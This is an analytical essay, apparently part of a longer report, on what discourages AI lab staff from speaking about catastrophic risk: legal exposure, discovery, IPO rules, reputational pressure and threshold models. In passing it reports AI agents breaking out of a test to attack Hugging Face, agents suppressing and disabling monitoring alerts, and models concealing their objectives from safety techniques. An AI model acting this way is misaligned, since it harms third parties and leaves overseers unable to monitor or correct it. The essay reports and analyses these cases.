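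Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information but hadn't posted about safety. If it only warned them, the posts probably mattered, but if it fired them too, the company's explanation would be much more credible.

Without that evidence, colleagues will draw their own conclusions about the firings. Those who suspect that the posts contributed have a reason to post less. If they believe OpenAI's account instead, they have a reason to be more guarded with outside evaluators, who are among the few people able to check a lab's claims about its models.

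### Staff who criticise their employer and stay

Some current employees do criticise their company by name. In October 2025 Calvin accused OpenAI of using subpoenas to intimidate its critics while California was debating SB 53. In August a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena for all his private communications about the bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that "this doesn't seem great". He urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", though he also agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI.

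Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI, Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Kwon wrote that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. Encode had supported Musk's side in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI. Calvin says Musk does not fund Encode.

Achiam, a senior employee, publicly rebuked OpenAI over a live controversy and kept his job. Yet he introduced the criticism as "possibly a risk to my whole career". If the head of a team thought that, a junior researcher with the same objection may well have said nothing. Achiam was also criticising how the company treated its opponents, which the press had already covered, so he did not have to reveal a secret or give a view on catastrophic risk.

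Other staff have spoken about catastrophic risk itself. Hubinger and Marks of Anthropic did so in September 2026, and Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team called for the industry to slow down. So neither company can be enforcing a complete ban on alarming statements by named employees. It is less clear how much more they tolerate. Anthropic says publicly that AI could be extremely dangerous, so an employee who agrees isn't contradicting the company. An employee who wrote under their own name that Anthropic exaggerates the danger would be a harder test of its tolerance.

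### "In a personal capacity"

Achiam wrote in a personal capacity, and Marks opened his thread by saying that he was doing the same and wasn't speaking for Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. Legally, such a disclaimer helps the company more than the employee. If someone argues that the company made the statement, a court may ask whether listeners could reasonably have thought the speaker had authority to make it. A clear disclaimer helps the company argue that they couldn't, although it may help less when the speaker is a senior executive.

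The disclaimer doesn't release the speaker from a confidentiality agreement or generally stop a private employer in the United States from firing them. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might protect a researcher who campaigns for an AI law, with or without a disclaimer. De Kraker had clearly labelled his ranking as his own opinion, but that didn't help him because xAI's stated objection was to a fact in the post.

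Readers may not give the disclaimer much weight either, since they are paying attention because of the speaker's job. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentioned Marks's personal capacity and his position at Anthropic in the same sentence. That was fair reporting, but a reader who remembers only "Anthropic safety lead" will probably attribute the warning to Anthropic. The disclaimer also fits a personal view such as "I think the risk is 10 percent" better than it fits Marks's claim that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. He was reporting what other people believe, and his claim carries weight because he works among them.

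The press office probably didn't write a personal post that carries the disclaimer, so the post is better evidence of a private view than a company statement, though weaker than an anonymous answer.

### Share offerings

A company that sells shares to the public has new reasons to worry about what its staff post. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed an S-1, the document US companies submit to the securities regulator before their first public share sale. Hubinger and Marks had posted their warnings the month before, when, according to Randall (2026), Anthropic was already seeking a $2 trillion valuation. The planned sale evidently didn't stop them. But a commentary in The State of AI argued that if the company played down the danger in its filing, Hubinger would be on record contradicting it.

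The news site The Information reported in July that Anthropic might require employees to sell shares through preset plans, a rule about trading rather than speech. An employee with such a plan fixes the amount, timing and price of sales in advance, so that secrets they learn later can't influence their trades. Companies usually reserve these plans for executives, directors and some finance and legal staff. Anthropic was considering them for ordinary employees because it wanted information to keep flowing freely inside the company, according to a Chinese summary of the report, *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026). Anthropic had apparently not reached a decision.

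This could affect speech indirectly. Amodei gives staff two long talks a month about his views and sometimes shares his opinions on the company's internal messaging system, but he limits who can see certain information about AI progress. If Anthropic stays this open after listing, many employees will have well-informed views about the risks. More people will also be able to reveal something that moves the share price, giving the company a stronger motive to police what they post. Restricting information internally would ease that problem, but fewer employees would then know enough to warn anyone.

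OpenAI's staff may not face these pressures for some time. In September 2026 Altman called a stock market debut "ill-advised", Randall reports.

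## Legal exposure created by what staff say

Even a lab that never lists on a stock exchange has a reason to want its staff to write cautiously, because an opposing lawyer may one day read their messages aloud in court. The argument has four steps:

1. A company's liability for harm often depends on what it knew or could have foreseen.
2. What staff say about a danger is evidence of what the company knew.
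3. In a lawsuit, the other side can obtain internal messages.
4. Lawyers therefore have reason to discourage staff from writing bluntly about catastrophe.

### When liability depends on knowledge

To win a negligence case, a claimant must usually show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. If an engineer had emailed a manager a month earlier to say "the agents can reach the internet from the test environment", the hospital's lawyers would have very strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm.

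An email that said "I think there's a 20 percent chance AI kills everyone" would help plaintiffs much less than one about a particular test, because a bare estimate is as vague in a negligence case as in a whistleblower's report. It might still sway jurors, who could wonder why people with that belief ran the test at all. Nobody could sue after extinction, so talk of extinction matters in court only if it affects lawsuits over smaller harms. For example, Allan Brooks is suing OpenAI over a mental health crisis that Brooks blames on ChatGPT. The complaint, published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), calls the crisis the "foreseeable consequence" of a decision to cut safety testing. Emails about that testing would matter far more to the case than anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

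A company's knowledge of a risk matters most when a claimant seeks punitive damages, which punish the company instead of compensating the victim. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety. An officer, director or managing agent of the company must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it, so a junior engineer's fears would do little to support the claim unless someone senior knew about them.

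Some legal claims don't depend on what the company knew. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a wrongful-death suit, includes claims for both strict liability for defective design and negligence. A lack of emails showing that staff were worried would not defeat the design claim.

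Ignorance isn't a reliable defence to negligence, since the test includes what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Researchers have for years published warnings that AI systems could evade human control, so a lab can't make that danger unforeseeable by keeping it out of its emails. A written warning can help a company that acted on it, because it shows that the company took care, while the most damaging record is a specific warning that managers ignored.

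### Whether a court will hear an employee's words

Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. US federal courts make an exception for an employee's statement offered against the employer, if it concerned a matter within their job and they made it while still employed there. The employee doesn't need permission to speak for the company, so a safety researcher who posts about safety "in a personal capacity" could still create evidence against their employer.

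California's state courts are stricter and generally require that the employee have authority to speak for the company on the subject, which usually means someone senior. A judge might refuse to admit a junior researcher's message that "the monitoring doesn't work" as proof that the monitoring failed, but might well admit it as proof that the manager who received it had been warned. So a warning sent to a manager usually creates more legal risk for the company than the same remark sent to a teammate.

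These limits don't apply to a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed employee who said that people at OpenAI planned a launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". It also quotes attacks on Altman's honesty by Sutskever and by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. The public can read these quotes long before a judge decides whether a jury may hear them.

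Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Altman of having "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In the complaint, Uthmeier claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". Before discovery, public statements are often the strongest evidence a claimant has. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has reason to worry about what its staff say in posts and interviews as well as in emails.

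### What discovery reaches

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and messages, including work email and chat, and sometimes material on personal phones that staff used for work. Companies must also stop deleting relevant material once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told Altman to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

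Officials can quickly pick up what unnamed sources tell reporters. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters story from 11 days earlier, in which such sources said OpenAI had taken about a week to notice the attack.

In discovery, the other side can ask only for material relevant to the case, so a researcher's view on extinction would probably stay out of a copyright dispute. Attorney-client privilege protects messages that seek or give legal advice. Judges can also let the opposing lawyers read a document while keeping it from the public, and many cases settle before anyone outside the two sides sees the documents. Staff who assume every message will end up in a newspaper are overestimating the risk, but the assumption could still change what they write.

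### Google's "Communicate with Care" training

Competition cases about Google's app store, search engine and advertising business provide unusually good evidence that a company can teach its staff to write with lawsuits in mind. The evidence did not concern AI risk, and the judges made no finding about what AI researchers at Google say or believe.

In September 2008 Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, asked employees in a memo to "think twice before you write about hot topics". He also announced in it that "off the record" would become the default setting for the company's chat program. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*, which collects extracts from the case record, quotes a training course called "Communicate with Care". In one exercise an employee wants to email a colleague about a sensitive subject, and the course advises: "Don't send the email.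 Chat 'off the record' via Hangouts instead." The reason given in the course is that Google did not keep those chats as it kept emails.

Legal Dive reports that Google also told employees to copy a lawyer on certain emails so that the emails could become privileged. *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged just to show they were confidential.

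Three federal judges criticised Google for this:

- In March 2023 James Donato found that Google had falsely assured the court that it was preserving evidence "without saying a word about Chats", as Legal Dive reported. His remedy was to tell the jury that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google.
- In August 2024 Amit Mehta wrote of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had gone on deleting chats after 24 hours even though it knew about an antitrust investigation, Above the Law (2024) reports. Mehta imposed no penalty because the government had enough evidence without the chats and didn't need to prove intent, according to PYMNTS, but he warned that Google "may not be so fortunate" next time.
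- Leonie Brinkema said that the Walker memo contained "incredible smoking guns". PYMNTS notes that Google has denied wrongdoing and says it handed over millions of documents.

At least some employees followed the course's advice. An appendix to the advertising case contains nine single-spaced pages of examples, including one in which Pichai asked to change a chat's settings. The examples show people moving sensitive conversations to a place where no court could later read them, but not how many others stopped having such conversations.

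An engineer who makes a blunt remark in a disappearing chat has still told a colleague what they think, so only outsiders lose that information. If the engineer says nothing, managers may never hear of the danger either. Some people also send messages such as "I'm satisfied that we tested this thoroughly" because they expect a lawyer to read them. Calm internal messages are therefore weak evidence that staff were calm.

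Lawyers at AI labs may give similar advice about discussing catastrophe, but that is a guess. They face much the same incentive, though Donato's ruling shows that deleting messages can hurt a company more than keeping them. A prudent lawyer would now tell staff to keep their messages and avoid speculating in them. That advice is lawful and would leave much less evidence than Google's deletions did.

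### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days in July and accessed five customer datasets. KQED reports that OpenAI had told its models to hack as part of a test but hadn't told them to break into another company.

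California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway in an environment with exploitable flaws. He partly bases this on the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

Bonta also cites "current and former employees of OpenAI" who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The words closely match the public warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, so they probably didn't come from a leaked message. Bonta uses them to argue that stronger controls are urgent. They would be poor evidence that OpenAI foresaw this attack, because they don't mention Hugging Face, test environments or cybersecurity.

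OpenAI's safety publications appear in the complaint too. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two of them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after the attack, so they can't show what OpenAI knew in July. They are more relevant to whether the danger continues and whether a judge should order changes.

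Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI left out, so a lab whose lawyers respond to the case by publishing less about its failures could still be sued. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that's right, he filed the case without seeing much of what staff wrote to each other, and discovery could change the case considerably.

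OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The amount at stake is hard to estimate. Bonta wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts can also count violations by the number of people deceived, which could make the total much larger because ChatGPT has so many users. Bonta is also asking the court to take any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how OpenAI works.

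Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings to prove that the company knew about the risks, and its reassurances to prove that it was deceptive. The table shows how these two arguments combine in a hypothetical case in which a lab's AI agents escape from a test and damage someone else's computers.

| What staff wrote internally | What the lab told the public | What a claimant could argue |
|---|---|---|
| "The test environment may leak." | "Our tests are secure." | The lab knew of the danger and lied about it. |
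| "The test environment may leak." | "Our test environment may leak." | The lab knew of the danger and ran the test anyway. |
| Nothing | "Our tests are secure." | The lab should have known, and had no basis for its claim. |
| Nothing | Nothing | The lab should have known. |

A lab reduces its legal exposure by removing either the internal warning or the public reassurance, but only removing the reassurance makes the public better informed. Fixing the test environment would be better than either.

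### California's ban on false statements about risk

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. It also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies that earn more than $500 million a year face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

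Under the ban, internal messages can also be used as evidence that a public statement was not made in good faith. Suppose a spokesperson says "our models pose no catastrophic risk" a week after the company's testers told executives that a model had helped design a biological weapon. The testers' report would make a defence of good faith very difficult. A company that expects its messages to come out in court therefore has a reason to avoid false reassurance as well as blunt emails.

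The ban also covers exaggeration. A lab that invented a frightening test result to impress investors or legislators would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, as would a lab that hid a real result.

SB 53's ban on materially false statements probably doesn't cover most of the gap between what staff believe privately and what they say in public. A lab employee who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and tells a conference "I'm optimistic that we'll manage this" has made a vague prediction about a whole industry, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it materially false. The ban also applies to the developer, so a personal post breaks it only if the employee was speaking for the company. Other parts of SB 53 require large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require them to publish what their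 staff believe.

Disputes so far concern what companies do more than what they believe. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied the claim.

### Anthropic's S-1

Securities law gives a company more reason to disclose risks. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains a materially false claim or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The law that protects many forecasts by listed companies doesn't cover initial public offerings. A company preparing to list therefore has good reason to add a warning, which takes little effort and could prevent an expensive lawsuit.

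Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would handle the possible end of civilisation, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor". Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that when Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization".

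Anthropic wrote that misaligned or self-preserving systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and misbehaviour in that work could undermine it or carry over into future models. The company also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure alignment. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

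Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing. That is a poor measure of how worried the company is about AI, because those pages also cover its dispute with the Pentagon, possible nationalisation and Dario Amodei's reputation. Lawyers also tend to include any risk that a disappointed investor might later raise.

The phrase "within our organization" is more informative because it is a claim about what people at the company believe. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion stated in a registration statement can be false if the speaker doesn't hold it, and can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. An S-1 is a registration statement, so it is one of the few public documents in which a difference between stated and private belief can itself be unlawful. Hubinger's post would therefore have been a legal problem for a reassuring prospectus,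 especially its statement, quoted by Axios, that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The September posts may not have caused Anthropic to add the phrase. More than a thousand lab employees had already warned in a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI could outrun people's ability to control it, and the company had submitted a confidential draft even earlier, on 1 June. If that draft already contained the phrase, the September posts can't have caused it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that companies must make confidential drafts public at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, so the wording can be checked then.

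Nolan suggests that Anthropic's risk disclosures may be the wildest ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the labs closely, complains that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones, and tries to sound like a normal business. Anthropic also tells investors that its core plan is to automate AI research, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

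The two judgements are compatible, because Nolan is comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing the filing with how dangerous the technology may be. Mowshowitz seems right about the wording. "Could pose existential risks" is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in four, and none of the passages Nolan quotes gives a probability. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. An investor who read only the quoted warning probably wouldn't guess a number that high.

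Being vague about the probability of extinction probably carries little legal risk for Anthropic. Securities law requires disclosure of facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and extinction hardly affects the choice between Anthropic's shares and anyone else's, since it would make both worthless. A smaller disaster that led to lawsuits or a government ban would matter much more to that choice. Anthropic can also argue that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of extinction. So the document covers the kinds of harm Anthropic fears at length, but investors learn very little from it about how likely its leaders think the worst ones are.

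### Whether these rules reach an engineer's post

US law forbids a company from offering shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement. Regulators count publicity that stirs up investors' interest as an offer, so companies preparing to list often tell staff to say little. If a company breaks the rule, the regulator can delay the sale, and people who bought shares may be able to demand their money back. This problem arose in 2004 when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed. Google added the interview to its prospectus in response.

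Anthropic's 1 June announcement shows how cautious companies become. Anthropic wrote that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement and had not set the number of shares or their price. It also wrote that the announcement was not an offer to sell securities, and cited Rule 135, which permits such brief notices. A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so the strictest version of the rules still applied when Hubinger and Marks posted in September.

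The two engineers' posts were still very unlikely to be offers of shares. Both engineers spoke for themselves, and a warning that a company's industry may kill everyone would not normally encourage people to invest in it. A post such as "our next model is so powerful that it frightens me" comes closer to being an offer, since investors may read it as advertising. Anthropic's reply to the resignation of Jacob Coxon was arguably riskier than either engineer's post, because it came from the company and praised its safeguards. City AM reports that Anthropic pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. But companies are generally allowed to keep publishing the kind of factual information they usually give customers, which probably covers much of that reply.

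The bigger legal problem is that investors could later use an engineer's post against the company. If Anthropic's shares collapsed after an accident, investors could cite Hubinger's words to argue that the company knew it had no plan. The company could answer that the words had been public since September 2026, so anyone who bought shares had the chance to read them.

Insider-trading law forbids people from buying or selling shares on important non-public information when they owe a duty not to, and from passing such information to someone else for personal benefit. An engineer who posts "I put extinction at 10 percent" has done neither. Revealing an unpublished test result to everyone at once usually isn't insider trading either, although it may well break a confidentiality agreement. An engineer who saw an alarming result, sold shares and then posted about the result could be in serious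 trouble for the sale.

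## Reputation among scientists, politicians and the public

Staff at AI labs face reputational pressure when they expect that saying what they believe will lower their standing with people outside the company. An engineer who posts "I put extinction at 10 percent" can change what other people think of them, even though the post probably breaks no law and their manager may not mind. A researcher might fear that a university will pass them over for a job, or that a senator's staff will stop returning their calls. Unlike a contract, this pressure works without anyone enforcing it. It also differs from conformity among colleagues, because the people whose opinion matters work elsewhere.

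Reputational pressure depends on the reaction a speaker expects, so someone may keep quiet for fear of ridicule that would never have come. It also depends on the audience, because scientists, politicians and the public disapprove of different things.

| Audience | What may cost a speaker standing | Likely effect on public estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Academics who find extinction talk unscientific | A high estimate, or any estimate at all | Lower, or none given |
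| Politicians who suspect lobbying | A warning, especially with a call for regulation | Lower |
| Critics who suspect marketing | A warning from someone who owns shares in a lab | Lower, or exaggerated to overcome disbelief |
| People in the AI safety community | A low estimate | Higher |

### Academic peers

Many lab researchers trained at universities, publish at academic conferences and may want an academic job one day. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, is the best-known evidence that their peers have priorities other than existential risk. Of the 3,718 AI researchers who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

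The question was open-ended and didn't mention existential risk or the long term. The UCL team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Another 4.0 percent of answers went under "alignment and control" and 1.0 percent under "disempowerment", and many lab staff would consider both part of the same fear. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the combined share is between 4.0 and 8.4 percent.

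A person's main worry is also a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction may still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. The 3 percent figure is therefore compatible with the median extinction estimate of 5 percent that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers in 2023.

The sample has limits too. In June and July 2024, the UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 percent finished it, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses. About 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so staff of frontier labs were probably a small minority. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3 percent share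 was about the same in academia and industry, but "industry" includes many companies that don't build frontier models.

The survey is indirect evidence of reputational pressure. More respondents named hype as their main worry (5.1 percent) than existential risk, so a lab researcher who warns of extinction is addressing a field where concern about exaggeration is more common. O'Donovan and colleagues call the AI safety field's focus "long-term" and "speculative", a judgement such a researcher might fear. But the survey didn't ask whether respondents would think less of a colleague who gave a high estimate of the risk. It also predates the events of 2026, which may have changed what academics consider respectable.

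### Politicians

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's cofounder and head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark wrote he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory.

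David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Within a week, the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company and Dario Amodei rebutted the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

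Clark had described his own fear, and Sacks treated it as a lobbying tactic by his company. Other lab employees could reasonably conclude that a personal essay might get their employer into trouble with the White House. A cofounder can withstand that more easily than a junior researcher. Anthropic kept speaking out after the attack, and in June 2026 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

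Sacks had left his post by September 2026 but kept up the criticism. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Even if it was, Coxon could still have been sincere, since people often coordinate to say things they believe.

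Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Slowing down is expensive, so a lab that did it would give strong evidence that its leaders were worried. But leaders who refused might be just as worried and believe that rivals would carry on, leaving the world no safer and their own company behind.

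Politicians are now divided over AI risk. According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. But Ted Cruz, a senator from Trump's party, publicly expressed alarm at Coxon's warning, and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Whether a researcher is taken seriously in Washington now depends on which politician they are talking to.

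### Critics who call it marketing

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, explains in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* how warnings of extinction could attract investment. Investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful, and warnings that it could end civilisation make it sound that way. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it.

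Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside what the executives believe and objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell as the September warnings spread. This counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing, at least in the short run, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence. The writer Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" in the full title of *Dear AI Companies*.

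Lab staff expect this criticism. Coxon's resignation posts included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." Some staff will decide that speaking isn't worth the trouble, and others may exaggerate. A researcher who believes the risk is 10 percent, but expects listeners to halve any number from a lab employee, could say 20 percent. Listeners who halved it would arrive at the researcher's real estimate, but those who took it literally would think the risk was twice as high as the researcher believes.

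### The safety community and the word "doomer"

Lab staff who work on safety often have friends, former colleagues and possible future employers in a community of nonprofits and online forums that takes extinction risk seriously. If they tell that community the risk is 1 percent, they may look as if they haven't understood the arguments or their salary has affected their judgement. This gives them a reason to state a higher number than they believe or to keep their estimate to themselves.

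The evidence for this pressure is thin and comes mostly from accounts by people in the community. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the label turns a belief based on evidence into an identity. It quotes an essay by the investor Paul Graham, who suggests that people can't think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity. If that is right, someone known as a doomer or an optimist will find it hard to publicly move their risk estimate toward the other side's. The mechanism is plausible, but the post doesn't measure how many people it affects.

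"Doomer" used to suggest someone who thought collapse was inevitable. In debates about AI, many people now use it for anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. That would include Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Karanam applies it to a group that includes many people who build AI systems. Because of this broader meaning, a moderate researcher who says 10 percent may find that readers group them with people who say 95, and may prefer to give no number.

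People who give low estimates now also risk being labelled "deniers". In September 2026 the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, whose title recalls the phrase "climate denier". One article doesn't establish a trend, but employees who think the danger is small can no longer assume that it is safe to say so.

### When everyone misreads everyone else

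The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification, or hiding one's real views, to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argued that people who hid their dislike of their governments had misled everyone, "including themselves", about whether an uprising could succeed. Each person saw a quiet public and concluded that the government was secure. Opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

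Such a mistake about other people's views is called pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think most of the others don't. Suppose seven of ten researchers at a lab want the industry to slow down, but each of the seven believes only one or two colleagues agree. All seven may keep quiet to avoid looking eccentric, and their silence then seems to confirm that few colleagues agree.

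Preference falsification, in which people misstate their own views, often causes pluralistic ignorance, in which they misjudge what others believe. People can also misjudge colleagues who have never discussed the subject. An anonymous survey could detect pluralistic ignorance by asking staff to estimate the risk and to guess their colleagues' average estimate. If the real average were 15 percent and the average guess were 5 percent, staff would be underestimating how worried their colleagues are.

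Staff can also overestimate how worried their colleagues are. For example, the members of a safety team might all privately put the risk at 3 percent but assume that everyone else puts it at 30 percent. Each would then be reluctant to sound complacent, and outsiders would think the team was frightened.

### The threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a group of this kind can suddenly change its behaviour. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no decision that depends on how many others have made the same choice, such as whether to join a strike.

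In warnings about AI, a person's threshold is the number of colleagues who must speak openly before that person joins them. Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. The researcher with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine stay the same, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers.

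Both cases follow the same rule. If *n* people speak in one round, *F(n)* people speak in the next, where *F(n)* is the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. The process stops when *F(n)* equals *n*.

| People already speaking (*n*) | *F(n)* with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | *F(n)* with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (stops here) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (never reached) |
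| 9 | 10 | 10 (never reached) |

The average threshold is 4.5 in the first group and 4.6 in the second, so the groups are almost identical, yet the first produces ten public warnings and the second produces one. Granovetter imagined the same contrast between two crowds of 100, with newspapers describing the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Journalists who count warnings from AI labs could make the same mistake.

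One person outside the lab can also get the rest of the second group to speak. If a former colleague who resigned speaks out, the group sees two speakers instead of one. The two people with threshold 2 then join, making four visible speakers, and soon all ten researchers have spoken. The public would think that worry had spread from one person to the whole lab, although nobody's estimate of the risk had changed.

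The order in which people speak publicly about AI risk is a poor guide to how worried each of them is. A researcher who puts the risk at 50 percent may wait until nine colleagues have spoken because their visa depends on the job, while a wealthy colleague who puts it at 5 percent may speak first.

Real groups are probably less fragile than this example. In Granovetter's model, people act exactly when their threshold is reached. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability of acting that rises as the number of participants approaches a person's threshold, and found that a little randomness made outcomes more predictable. In the stalled group of ten, the less random of their two main settings would give each person with threshold 2 about a 12 percent chance per round of speaking early. One of them would probably do so within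 a few rounds and might prompt the rest to speak.

Randomness doesn't get every group to act quickly, and strong feelings aren't enough either. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group whose members would all act if just one other person did. Under the strict rule, none of them ever acts, because nobody has a threshold of 0.

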